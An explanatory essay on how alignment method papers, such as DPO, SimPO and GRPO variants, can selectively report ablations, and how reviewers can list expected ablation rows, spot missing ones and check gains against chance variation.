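# Selective reporting of ablations in alignment method papers and how reviewers catch it

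## What an alignment method paper claims and what it can leave out

An alignment method paper proposes a way to train a language model to behave more as people want. Most of its evidence is a table of results. Some rows compare the new method with older ones. Others report ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the runs, comparisons or metrics, chosen after seeing the results, without saying so. If the missing runs are ablations, readers can believe that a method works for a reason that the authors' own experiments contradict. The omission is hard to spot from outside, because a table with a withheld row usually looks the same as it would if the authors had never run the experiment.

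### Post-training, RLHF and DPO

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. At that point it does little except continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

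Post-training is all training after this first stage. It includes instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic.

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers sample pairs of answers to the same prompts from an instruction-tuned model, and people pick the answer they prefer in each pair. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This process is cumbersome. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and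 colleagues, 2024) counts four models that must be held in memory at once.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the quantity that RLHF maximises: the average reward $r(x,y)$ for answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best possible model under that objective has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the new model's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's. Solving for the reward then gives

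$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)\bigr]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor and depends only on the prompt. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. So the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss (the number that training pushes down) that needs nothing but preference pairs and two sets of probabilities:

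$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which shows how much more or less likely training has made answer $y$.
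- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability.

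When training begins, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair drops to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes this as a known weakness and says nobody has established its practical effect.

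Weaknesses like that are one reason there are so many DPO variants. The loss takes only a few lines of code, and researchers who change one of them can train on the same public data, compare the result with DPO and have the basis for a paper. IPO changes the function applied to the preference probability, to reduce overfitting. ORPO drops the reference model. KTO uses single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO averages the log-probabilities over an answer's length. Each change has a rationale, but in Lambert's judgement the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. Researchers proposing a variant are therefore often trying to show a small effect among much larger ones.

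### What each row of a results table supports

Suppose a paper proposes a DPO variant with three new parts. The loss includes a set margin by which the preferred answer must win, and it gives more weight to pairs where the preference is clear. Before training, a filter removes pairs whose two answers are about equally good. The figures below are fictional win rates, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

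| Row | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, instruction tuning only | 24.0 |
| DPO | 35.0 |
| Full new method | 41.0 |
| Full method without the margin | 40.6 |
| Full method without the pair weights | 38.0 |
| Full method without the filter | 35.5 |

The top two rows are baselines. A baseline is what a new method is compared with, either an existing method or the starting model before the new training. The 17-point gap between the starting model and the full method shows only that the training has an effect. The six-point gain over DPO supports the claim that would go in the abstract, that the new method beats the old one. Neither comparison shows why the new method does better.

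The ablation rows show how much the score drops when each part is removed. Removing the margin lowers it by 0.4 points, little enough that a different seed might reverse the result. (The seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples, so changing it shows how much results vary by chance.) Removing the pair weights lowers the score by 3 points, and removing the filter lowers it by 5.5. Without the filter, the method is almost back to DPO, so the new loss on unfiltered data improves on DPO by about half a point. The three drops add up to 8.9 points, more than the method's total gain over DPO. That can happen when parts depend on each other, and here the weights seem to help only once the filter has cleaned the data.

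Now delete the margin row and the filter row. The paper still has a new loss, a six-point gain and an ablation in which part of the loss clearly matters, and every number left in the table is correct. Other researchers would copy the loss. Yet most of the gain depended on a data filter that might have done nearly as much for ordinary DPO. (Even the full table has no row for DPO on filtered data, which is the comparison that would settle it.)

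Lipton and Steinhardt made this complaint before DPO existed. Their 2018 paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed failure to identify the source of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field. They wrote that authors too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations when just one produced the improvement. The authors then appear to have done more work than their colleagues when they have done too little, and readers conclude that every tweak is necessary. Their main example came from Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of published advances in language modelling and found that the gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. When Melis and colleagues tuned the designs equally, a plain one that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.

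Lipton and Steinhardt, who included their own papers in their criticism of the field, called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. The celebrated 2012 paper on ImageNet image classification introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worth it. That excuse is harder to make for a typical DPO variant. Lambert recalls many papers from the height of the DPO debate, in late 2023, whose methods had incredible benchmark scores but saw no meaningful adoption.

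### Four ways to lose the filter row

Suppose a reviewer of the fictional paper wants to know what the filter contributes and can't find the answer in the text. The answer could be missing for four quite different reasons.

The model may never have been trained without the filter. A reviewer can see that the method section describes a component with no matching row in the results, which is enough to call the evidence for that component missing.

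Or they trained it, saw 35.5 and left the result out. The reviewer sees the same thing as in the other three histories. Only this history can be selective reporting in the strict sense, and even then the reason may be mundane, perhaps that the run had a bug and nobody had time to repeat it. Occasionally the run leaves a trace, such as a leftover setting in the released code or a figure in an earlier draft, but often it leaves none.

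A third possibility is that the row is in an appendix. Anyone who looks can find it, and putting it there need not be concealment. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, tested DPO without its weighting of training pairs. DPO gives a pair of answers more weight the more wrongly the model currently ranks them, and when they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. The main text reports this finding and directs readers to the supporting table in the appendix. Using an appendix is a problem when the row undercuts a claim in the main text and the main text doesn't mention it.

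Finally, a paper may include the row in its main table but not discuss it. It may report 35.5 and still credit the new loss, or report 40.6 for the method without its margin and still call the margin essential. A reader can catch this from the paper alone by checking each sentence about a component against its row.

A reader cannot tell from a paper alone whether a missing ablation was never run or was run and left out. Examining more papers does not always help. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), a work of statistical theory, considers researchers who look at an estimate, infer whether the true effect is probably positive, and publish on that basis. In one example, the published test statistics have exactly the distribution that honest reporting of positive effects would give, although the true effect is negative for a third of the published results. That result concerns a whole literature,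 and a single table of six rows gives a reviewer far less evidence. The reviewer can fairly ask for the missing row but cannot infer from its absence that anyone hid it.

### From submission to final version

Most machine learning papers appear at conferences, which review them on a fixed schedule. Authors submit an anonymous paper by a deadline, reviewers assess it in writing, and the authors reply in a rebuttal. The reviewers then discuss the paper with the area chair, who oversees them. After the conference announces its decision, authors upload the final version of each accepted paper.

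Authors can add an ablation after submission, though the rules vary by conference. ICLR lets them revise the paper during the discussion period and raises the page limit from nine to ten to fit new results. NeurIPS's 2025 guidance allowed new results in the rebuttal but no revised paper until the final version, so an ablation that a reviewer requested may for some time appear only in a reply on the review site.

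### Why authors leave ablations out

Lack of space is the weakest excuse for omitting an ablation. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text and ICML eight, but neither counts appendices toward the limit. A page limit can therefore explain why a row of results is in the appendix, but not why it is missing from the paper entirely. Reviewers may not read a row that is moved to the appendix, though, since ICLR does not require them to read appendices.

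Compute is a better reason for leaving out an ablation. Every ablation row needs at least one more training run, and sometimes a new search for good settings. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 Think, instruction tuning alone involved trying four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours in total. DPO took much less compute: the same team needed about 18 hours for a full sweep, with 64 GPUs per job. A small laboratory may not have the compute even for that. But this reason quickly weakens for smaller models, and Lipton and Steinhardt thought that in many cases better practice would take only a few extra days of experiments.

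The team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations before it had a final model. That is more than any paper could print or anyone would read, so leaving runs out is normal. It becomes a problem when a missing run bears on a claim the paper makes.

Deadlines probably explain many of the gaps. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) looked at 50 ICLR submissions whose reviewers had asked for specific missing ablations. In 41 of them, the authors added the experiments during the rebuttal or in a later revision. So most of these ablations were feasible within months, though the count doesn't show how many authors already had the results.

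Besides these innocent causes, researchers have incentives to omit ablations. Reviewers value novelty, and a paper looks less novel if an ablation shows that a new component does nothing. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), a paper on object-detection networks, notes that researchers often run ablations to justify a design after the fact. Someone trying to justify a design is less inclined to report that it failed. Finding that a component is useless is also a small negative result, and machine learning researchers publish few of those. *Position* (2024) argues for publishing more, and lists bad incentives for researchers among the consequences of publishing so few. NeurIPS now has a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, but expects the bar for them to be high.

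A comparison from psychology gives a rough idea of how much such filtering can matter. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of standard papers but only 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Some of the gap may come from researchers saving their riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison on ablation rows.

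Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, observe that publishing a new positive finding takes much less evidence than overturning an old one, which may need several teams. Reviewers have some influence before a finding is published. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that they ask whether they would have accepted a paper if the authors had done a worse job. For the fictional paper, the worse job would be leaving the margin and filter rows out of the table. A reviewer who would accept that version and reject the full one gives the authors a reason to delete those rows.

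## Listing the ablations a paper owes and finding the missing ones

It is safer for a reviewer to start with the method section and write down which ablations the paper's claims need before opening the results table. The table shows only the comparisons that the authors chose to print.

### From differences to expected rows

A reviewer can start with the closest baseline, the existing method that would need the fewest changes to become the new one. For most DPO variants this is DPO itself. The reviewer then lists every difference between the two, starting with the loss terms, which authors usually advertise. The training data may also differ, either in which pairs it contains or in who labelled them. Other possible differences are the reference model, any normalization (division by a length, a count or a standard deviation) and the schedule, which includes the learning rate, the number of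 passes over the data and the warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from zero. Authors tend to put these details in an implementation appendix, which readers interested in the main idea may never read.

Each difference between the method and its baseline becomes an expected row in the ablation table, showing the full method with only that difference reverted. Some differences don't need a run. For example, if the authors tuned the learning rate separately for both methods and take no credit for it, the issue is whether they tuned fairly, which an ablation won't settle. For the remaining differences, the reviewer checks whether each row exists, which models it covers, and whether the text describes its result accurately.

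### When removing parts one at a time misleads

Most ablation tables remove parts one at a time from the full method. Each row then measures a part in the company of all the others, which tells a reader whether it is safe to drop. It doesn't tell them what the part would do for plain DPO. Take the fictional paper again, with its new loss and its data filter. Its published rows fill three cells of a grid:

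| | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 35.0 | ? |
| New loss | 35.5 | 41.0 |

If the empty cell is 40.5, the filter is worth 5.5 points with either loss and the new loss adds half a point. If it is 35.5, neither change does much alone and the six-point gain needs both. The published numbers are identical in the two cases. Write $s_{00}$ for the score with neither part, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the scores with one part each, and $s_{11}$ for the score with both. The interaction is then

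$$I = s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}$$

It comes to 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. Only an experiment with all four cells can measure it.

A factorial design tests every combination of a method's parts. It takes $2^k$ runs for $k$ parts, which is 8 for three parts and 128 for seven, so it is impractical for a long list. Testing each part twice, once by removing it from the full method and once by adding it to the baseline, takes only $2k+2$ runs, or 16 for seven parts. If the two estimates for a part disagree, it interacts with another part, and it is worth running a factorial design on that part and the one it most likely interacts with. A reviewer has grounds to ask for a factorial design when two parts affect the same quantity, such as answer length, or when the drops from single removals add up to far more than the whole gain.

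### SimPO's three changes

SimPO is a good test of the procedure, because its loss is short and its record is unusually full. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)\,] - \gamma\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad a_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

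Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, so $a_\theta(x,y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The target margin $\gamma$ is how far the preferred answer must win by. The other symbols mean what they do in the DPO loss. SimPO's loss differs from DPO's in three ways. It drops the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averages each log-probability over the answer's length, and adds a margin. Both methods trained on the same data, so the paper should include three ablation rows: SimPO without length normalization, SimPO with $\gamma = 0$, and SimPO with the reference model put back.

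The main ablation table has the first two but no row for the third, although "reference-free" is in the paper's subtitle. The main claim rests on four settings, the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The team did the instruction tuning for the Base versions and started from a finished chat model for the Instruct versions. The ablations cover only the two Mistral settings.

In July 2024, some weeks after the first release, Meng and colleagues added an appendix because other researchers had asked whether length normalization and the margin would help DPO. Its rows and the earlier ones cover six of the eight possible combinations. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Length control statistically adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

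| Reference model | Length normalization | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No (this is DPO) | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | no row | no row |
| No | No | No | no row | no row |
| No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes (this is SimPO) | 21.5 | 32.1 |

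The abstract reports that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points, the gap between 21.5 and 15.1 on Mistral-Base. In the appendix, DPO with length normalization scores 21.0 in the same setting, so that one change accounts for 5.9 of the 6.4 points with the reference model still in place. Removing the reference model too lowers the score to 16.8, and adding the margin brings it back up. (On the raw win rate, length normalization recovers less, 5.2 of 8.3 points.) The abstract attributes SimPO's success to a reward that averages log-probabilities and needs no reference model. The appendix result supports the averaging, but there is little sign that removing the reference model raised the score in the setting that produced the headline number, though it did reduce the compute needed for training.

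On Mistral-Instruct, almost everything reverses. Adding length normalization to DPO lowers its score by 5.1 points, which Meng and colleagues describe only as no benefit. Yet removing it from SimPO lowers the score by 13 points, the largest length-controlled drop in their ablation table. Someone who read only the removal row might well add length normalization to DPO and make it worse.

The clash plausibly comes from how DPO and SimPO handle length. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it falls as an answer gets longer. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls in much the same way, so part of the length effect cancels. SimPO has no such subtraction and relies only on averaging over tokens to correct for length. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text.

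Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, offer a second look at the same component. Their method lets SimPO's margin vary from pair to pair, and an appendix compares DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO without length normalization on four models. Check the column order before using it. This table runs Llama 3, Mistral, Llama 3 v0.2 (the same model with preference labels from a stronger reward model) and Gemma 2. The paper's main ablation table puts Llama 3 v0.2 first. A reader who carries that order over will set 42.4 beside 55.6 and find a 13-point collapse that never happened. The DPO row settles the matter, since its length-controlled scores here (40.2, 20.3, 51.1 and 70.2) nearly match those in the main results (40.2, 20.3, 51.9 and 70.4). With the columns in the right place, SimPO's scores with and without length normalization (LN) are:

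| Model | Length-controlled, with LN | Length-controlled, without | Raw, with LN | Raw, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 43.8 | 42.4 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 30.2 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct v0.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 72.4 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

Length normalization raises the length-controlled win rate by 6.4 points on one model and very little on the others. Removing it raises the raw win rate on every model, perhaps because the models then write longer answers and the judge scores those higher.

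On Mistral-Instruct, with the same loss and the same preference data, removing length normalization lowers the score by 13 points in one paper and not at all in the other. Wu and colleagues mention that updates to the underlying models forced them to rerun SimPO, which may explain some of the difference. If I were reviewing these papers, I would first ask both teams about $\beta$. With averaging, a $\beta$ of 2.5 on a 250-token answer multiplies the summed log-probability by 0.01. Without averaging, the same $\beta$ multiplies it by 2.5, which is 250 times as much. An ablated run can fail for that reason alone if nobody retuned $\beta$.

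### RainbowPO's attempt to separate the components

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) broke more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its design is still worth copying, although the model is old and the ranking of components is mostly of historical interest. The paper added six of the components to DPO one at a time and averaged the change over two judges and two kinds of win rate. Length normalization raised the win rate by an average of 1.8 points, no other component raised it by more than 0.2, and the margin lowered it by 0.7.

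They also tested a combination missing from SimPO's grid, DPO with both length normalization and a margin. It scored 42.8, against 44.3 with length normalization alone. SimPO scored 48.4 in the same paper, so dropping the reference model seems to have helped on this model, although SimPO's score came after extra tuning that also raised DPO's from 41.9 to 43.7. Zhao and colleagues concluded that SimPO's margin is a stand-in for the reference model. In DPO, the reference model's two log-probabilities already act as a margin that differs for each pair, and SimPO replaces it with a constant. When two parts do the same job like this, removing only one gives a misleading measure of its effect.

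That idea led them to "reference mixing", a weighted blend of the two kinds of margin. Their tables give all four cells for mixing and length normalization, as length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as judge:

| | No length normalization | Length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reference model | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Mixed reference | 40.2 | 47.5 |

Adding mixing to DPO lowers the score by 1.7 points, but removing it from the pair also lowers the score, by 3.2. The two changes together gain 5.6 points, while their separate effects would predict 0.7. Zhao and colleagues also used a second judge, Llama 3 70B, and there the interaction has the opposite sign, because the pair gains 4.1 points while the separate effects predict 6.5. A factorial design can show that parts interact in one set of measurements, but it can't ensure that another set will agree.

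### GRPO's two divisions

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of $G$ answers to each question and gives each a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage, which sets how hard training pushes its probability up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

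The loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this step and dividing by the standard deviation both bias the result. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, and dividing by length spreads that penalty over the answer's tokens. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

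With eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one is right and 0.5 if four are, so the second effect gives the harder question about 1.5 times the weight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives this as the limit for groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. For very large groups, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that this weight grows without bound as $p$ nears 0 or 1.

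Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version on competition mathematics. Dr. GRPO was about as accurate, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The researchers report no run that removes only one division, so two of the four possible combinations are missing. The shorter answers probably come from removing the length division, given how it works. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging. Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show what removing the standard deviation contributed.

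Later experiments don't settle whether dividing by the standard deviation helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a run that removes only this division. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the change raised a score for honest expression of uncertainty by 0.06 on average, where rival methods reach about 0.67. *Many Right Answers* reports the opposite for a 2-billion-parameter recommendation system, where keeping the division helped. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changes the normalizations step by step on a 1-billion-parameter model. After a short run of 80 steps, Dr. GRPO beat a single standard run by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points on two seeds, which is about the spread between the seeds. The effect of the division may depend on the task, which is a reason to ask for its row in the ablation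 table each time.

### Visible traces of a missing row

Some missing ablations leave signs that a reader can find without seeing the authors' logs. Each sign has an ordinary explanation, which a reviewer can usually test with one question.

| Trace | Innocent explanation | Question that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A component has no row | The authors thought it routine and never tested it | Did you train a model without it, and what did it score? |
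| Ablations cover one model, the main claim four | Compute ran short | Did you ablate the others, and did you choose this model before seeing results? |
| A row changes or disappears between preprint versions | The authors fixed a bug or the judge model changed | What changed, and did you rerun the other rows too? |
| The code has a setting that the paper doesn't mention | It is a default from someone else's library | Was it on in the reported runs, and what happens without it? |
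| The chosen setting is outside the stated search range | The list describes only a first, coarse search | Which values did you try in all, for each method? |
| A rebuttal result is missing from the final version | The run was small or rushed, and the authors didn't trust it | Does the result still hold, and where can readers find it? |

In RainbowPO, Zhao and colleagues changed the warm-up and saw the score rise from 47.5 to 48.5, but their table of component removals has no row for that change. AlphaDPO has ablations for only two of its four models. Also, none of the four margins that Wu and colleagues finally used (0.15, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4) is among the three values they list as searched (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), so they evidently tried more settings than they listed. That is normal in research, and the list may just be out of date.

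Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. All five divide the loss by the answer's length, although the PPO formula does not. The researchers suspect this habit carried over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so the division is harmless. Anyone using those libraries could therefore have trained with length normalization without knowing it, and a list of differences based only on the published formulas would omit it.

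Mismatched numbers are often harmless. In the SimPO paper's main table, the baselines RRHF and CPO score 5.8 and 6.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark with Mistral-Base, but in the appendix they score 6.9 and 5.8. Somebody almost certainly swapped two cells, and no claim in the paper depends on which order is correct.

An ablation row that is reported but barely discussed can matter more than one that is missing. Wu and colleagues write that removing any of three parts of AlphaDPO leads to "significant performance drops". But on Mistral, removing one of them, a step that rescales the varying margin, lowers the length-controlled win rate only from 32.3 to 32.1 and raises the raw win rate. The claim is better supported on Arena-Hard, where the same removal lowers the score by about two points, and on Llama 3. Zhao and colleagues call every element of RainbowPO necessary for the best result. Removing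 reference mixing lowers the score from 51.7 to 50.5 under GPT-4 but raises it from 63.9 to 64.6 under their second judge. Both teams published these numbers, so a reviewer can ask them to narrow the claim to the models and judges for which it is true, without requesting a new experiment.

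## Checking whether the gain is larger than chance variation

Removing the margin from the fictional method lowers its score by 0.4 points. A team that trained and tested the same method twice would also get two different scores, so a reviewer should check whether the drop is larger than that variation before anyone tries to explain it. The six-point gain over DPO needs the same check.

### What an error bar covers

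Scores vary by chance for several reasons. Retraining with a new seed produces a slightly different model. The same model can give different answers to the same question, unless it always picks the most likely next token. The benchmark's questions are also a sample, and a different sample of similar questions would have produced a different score.

| What varies | How to measure it | What it tells a reader |
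|---|---|---|
| Training run | Train again with a new seed | Whether the method would work a second time |
| Sampled answers | Ask the same model the same questions again | Whether this model's score on this test is stable |
| Test questions | Look at how results vary from question to question | Whether the score would hold on similar questions |

A "±" in a results table can refer to any of these, so the NeurIPS checklist asks authors to state which. The number after it may be a standard deviation, which measures how much single scores vary, or a standard error, which measures how uncertain their average is. For an average of ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation.

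A column headed "STD" may not measure variation between training runs. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has such a column in an appendix table of raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The paper's method is a DPO variant that changes the shape of SimPO's reward, and is different from AlphaDPO. On Mistral 7B, SimPO has a win rate of 31.1 and an STD of 1.37, and AlphaPO has 34.1 and 1.40. The caption defines STD as variation "over different instructions", meaning the test prompts, and states that the results are for the best run. The table therefore doesn't show how much a second training run's score might differ, and a reader who mistook 1.37 for the spread over training seeds would have no basis for concluding that AlphaPO's lead is twice as large as the noise.

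The column is also a standard error, despite its name. Single wins and losses at a 31% win rate have a standard deviation of about 46 points. Dividing by the square root of 805, the number of prompts, gives 1.6, which is close to the published 1.37. (The judge in this benchmark gives graded preferences, not plain wins and losses, which probably accounts for the rest.)

### Standard errors for a score and for a difference

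A reviewer can estimate the variation due to test questions for almost any table, because it takes only the score and the number of questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

AIME, an American mathematics competition that many papers on reasoning use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year. A score of 30% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or about 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so it runs from 14% to 46%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

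A comparison has two uncertain scores in it, and if the errors are independent their squares add up:

$$\text{SE}(p_A - p_B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(p_A)^2 + \text{SE}(p_B)^2}$$

For two models that score near 30% on AIME, the standard error of the difference is 11.8 points. One would have to beat the other by about 23 points, or seven questions out of 30, to pass the usual 95% threshold. On AlpacaEval, at a 25% win rate, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the threshold is a little over 4 points.

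If the fictional paper used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error of its headline gain would be 2.4 points. The six-point gain would then be 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that this particular model beats this particular DPO model. The margin's 0.4 points is about a sixth of one standard error, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the margin helps.

AlphaPO's raw win rate is higher than SimPO's by 3.0 points on Mistral, 4.1 on Llama 3 and 1.1 on Llama 3 with labels from a stronger reward model, but lower by 1.5 on Gemma 2. By the formula, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, so only the Llama 3 gap of 4.1 points reaches the threshold, and only barely. This test is too strict, though, because it assumes that the two methods were tested on different questions.

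### Why paired comparisons are tighter

Some questions are easy for every model and some defeat them all. When two models answer the same questions, this shared difficulty raises or lowers both scores together and drops out of the difference. All the information about which model is better comes from the questions on which they disagree. If model A alone succeeds on $b$ questions and model B alone on $c$, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

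$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the fictional method wins on 330 of the 805 prompts and DPO wins on 282, and both win on 230 of the same prompts, then the new method alone wins on 100 and DPO alone on 52. The paired standard error is then 1.5 points, against 2.4 from the unpaired formula, so the six-point gain rises from 2.5 standard errors to almost four. If the two methods had succeeded on unrelated prompts, they would have disagreed on about 380 prompts instead of 152, and the paired formula would also have given 2.4. Pairing helps more when the models are more similar, and a method and its ablation are usually very similar.

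A reviewer who doubts a small gain can ask for two counts, $b$ and $c$, which the authors can compute from the answers they already have. Gupta and colleagues published similar information in heatmaps for Mistral and Llama 3, which show the share of prompts on which only AlphaPO beat the reference answer and the share on which only SimPO did. The first share was larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends routinely publishing paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation between the models' scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does such calculations for language model evaluations, using methods that are all decades old.

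### Reporting the best run

None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs. A team can have a narrow error bar over 805 prompts and still have benefited from a lucky seed, and it almost certainly has if it trained the model several times and kept the best result.

The size of this effect follows from a short derivation. Write the score of each run as $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $\mu$ is the method's true average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest of $n$ draws is below a value $z$ only when all $n$ of them are, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw is below $z$. The derivative of this is the density of the maximum, $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Averaging $z$ over that density gives the expected inflation:

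$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] - \mu \;=\; \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

The integral has no simple formula for large $n$, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. The last column below uses a standard deviation of 2.27 points, which Li (2026) measured for DPO over five training seeds in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*

| Runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | Points, if the spread is 2.27 |
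|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 |

A new method that is exactly as good as DPO will therefore appear to beat it by 3.5 points, on average, if the authors report their best of ten runs and train DPO only once. If they also report the best of ten DPO runs and the two methods' scores have the same spread, the inflation cancels on average. Picking the best of ten hyperparameter settings by benchmark score inflates the result by the same 3.5 points when the settings make no real difference.

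Ablation tables are especially vulnerable to chance variation because researchers naturally develop the full method over many runs, keep the best model, and then run each ablation once. With ten runs and a spread of 2.27 points, even components that do nothing will then seem to contribute about 3.5 points. That would be enough to explain the 3-point drop in the fictional table when the pair weights are removed. A reviewer should ask how many runs were done for the "full method" row and for each of the others.

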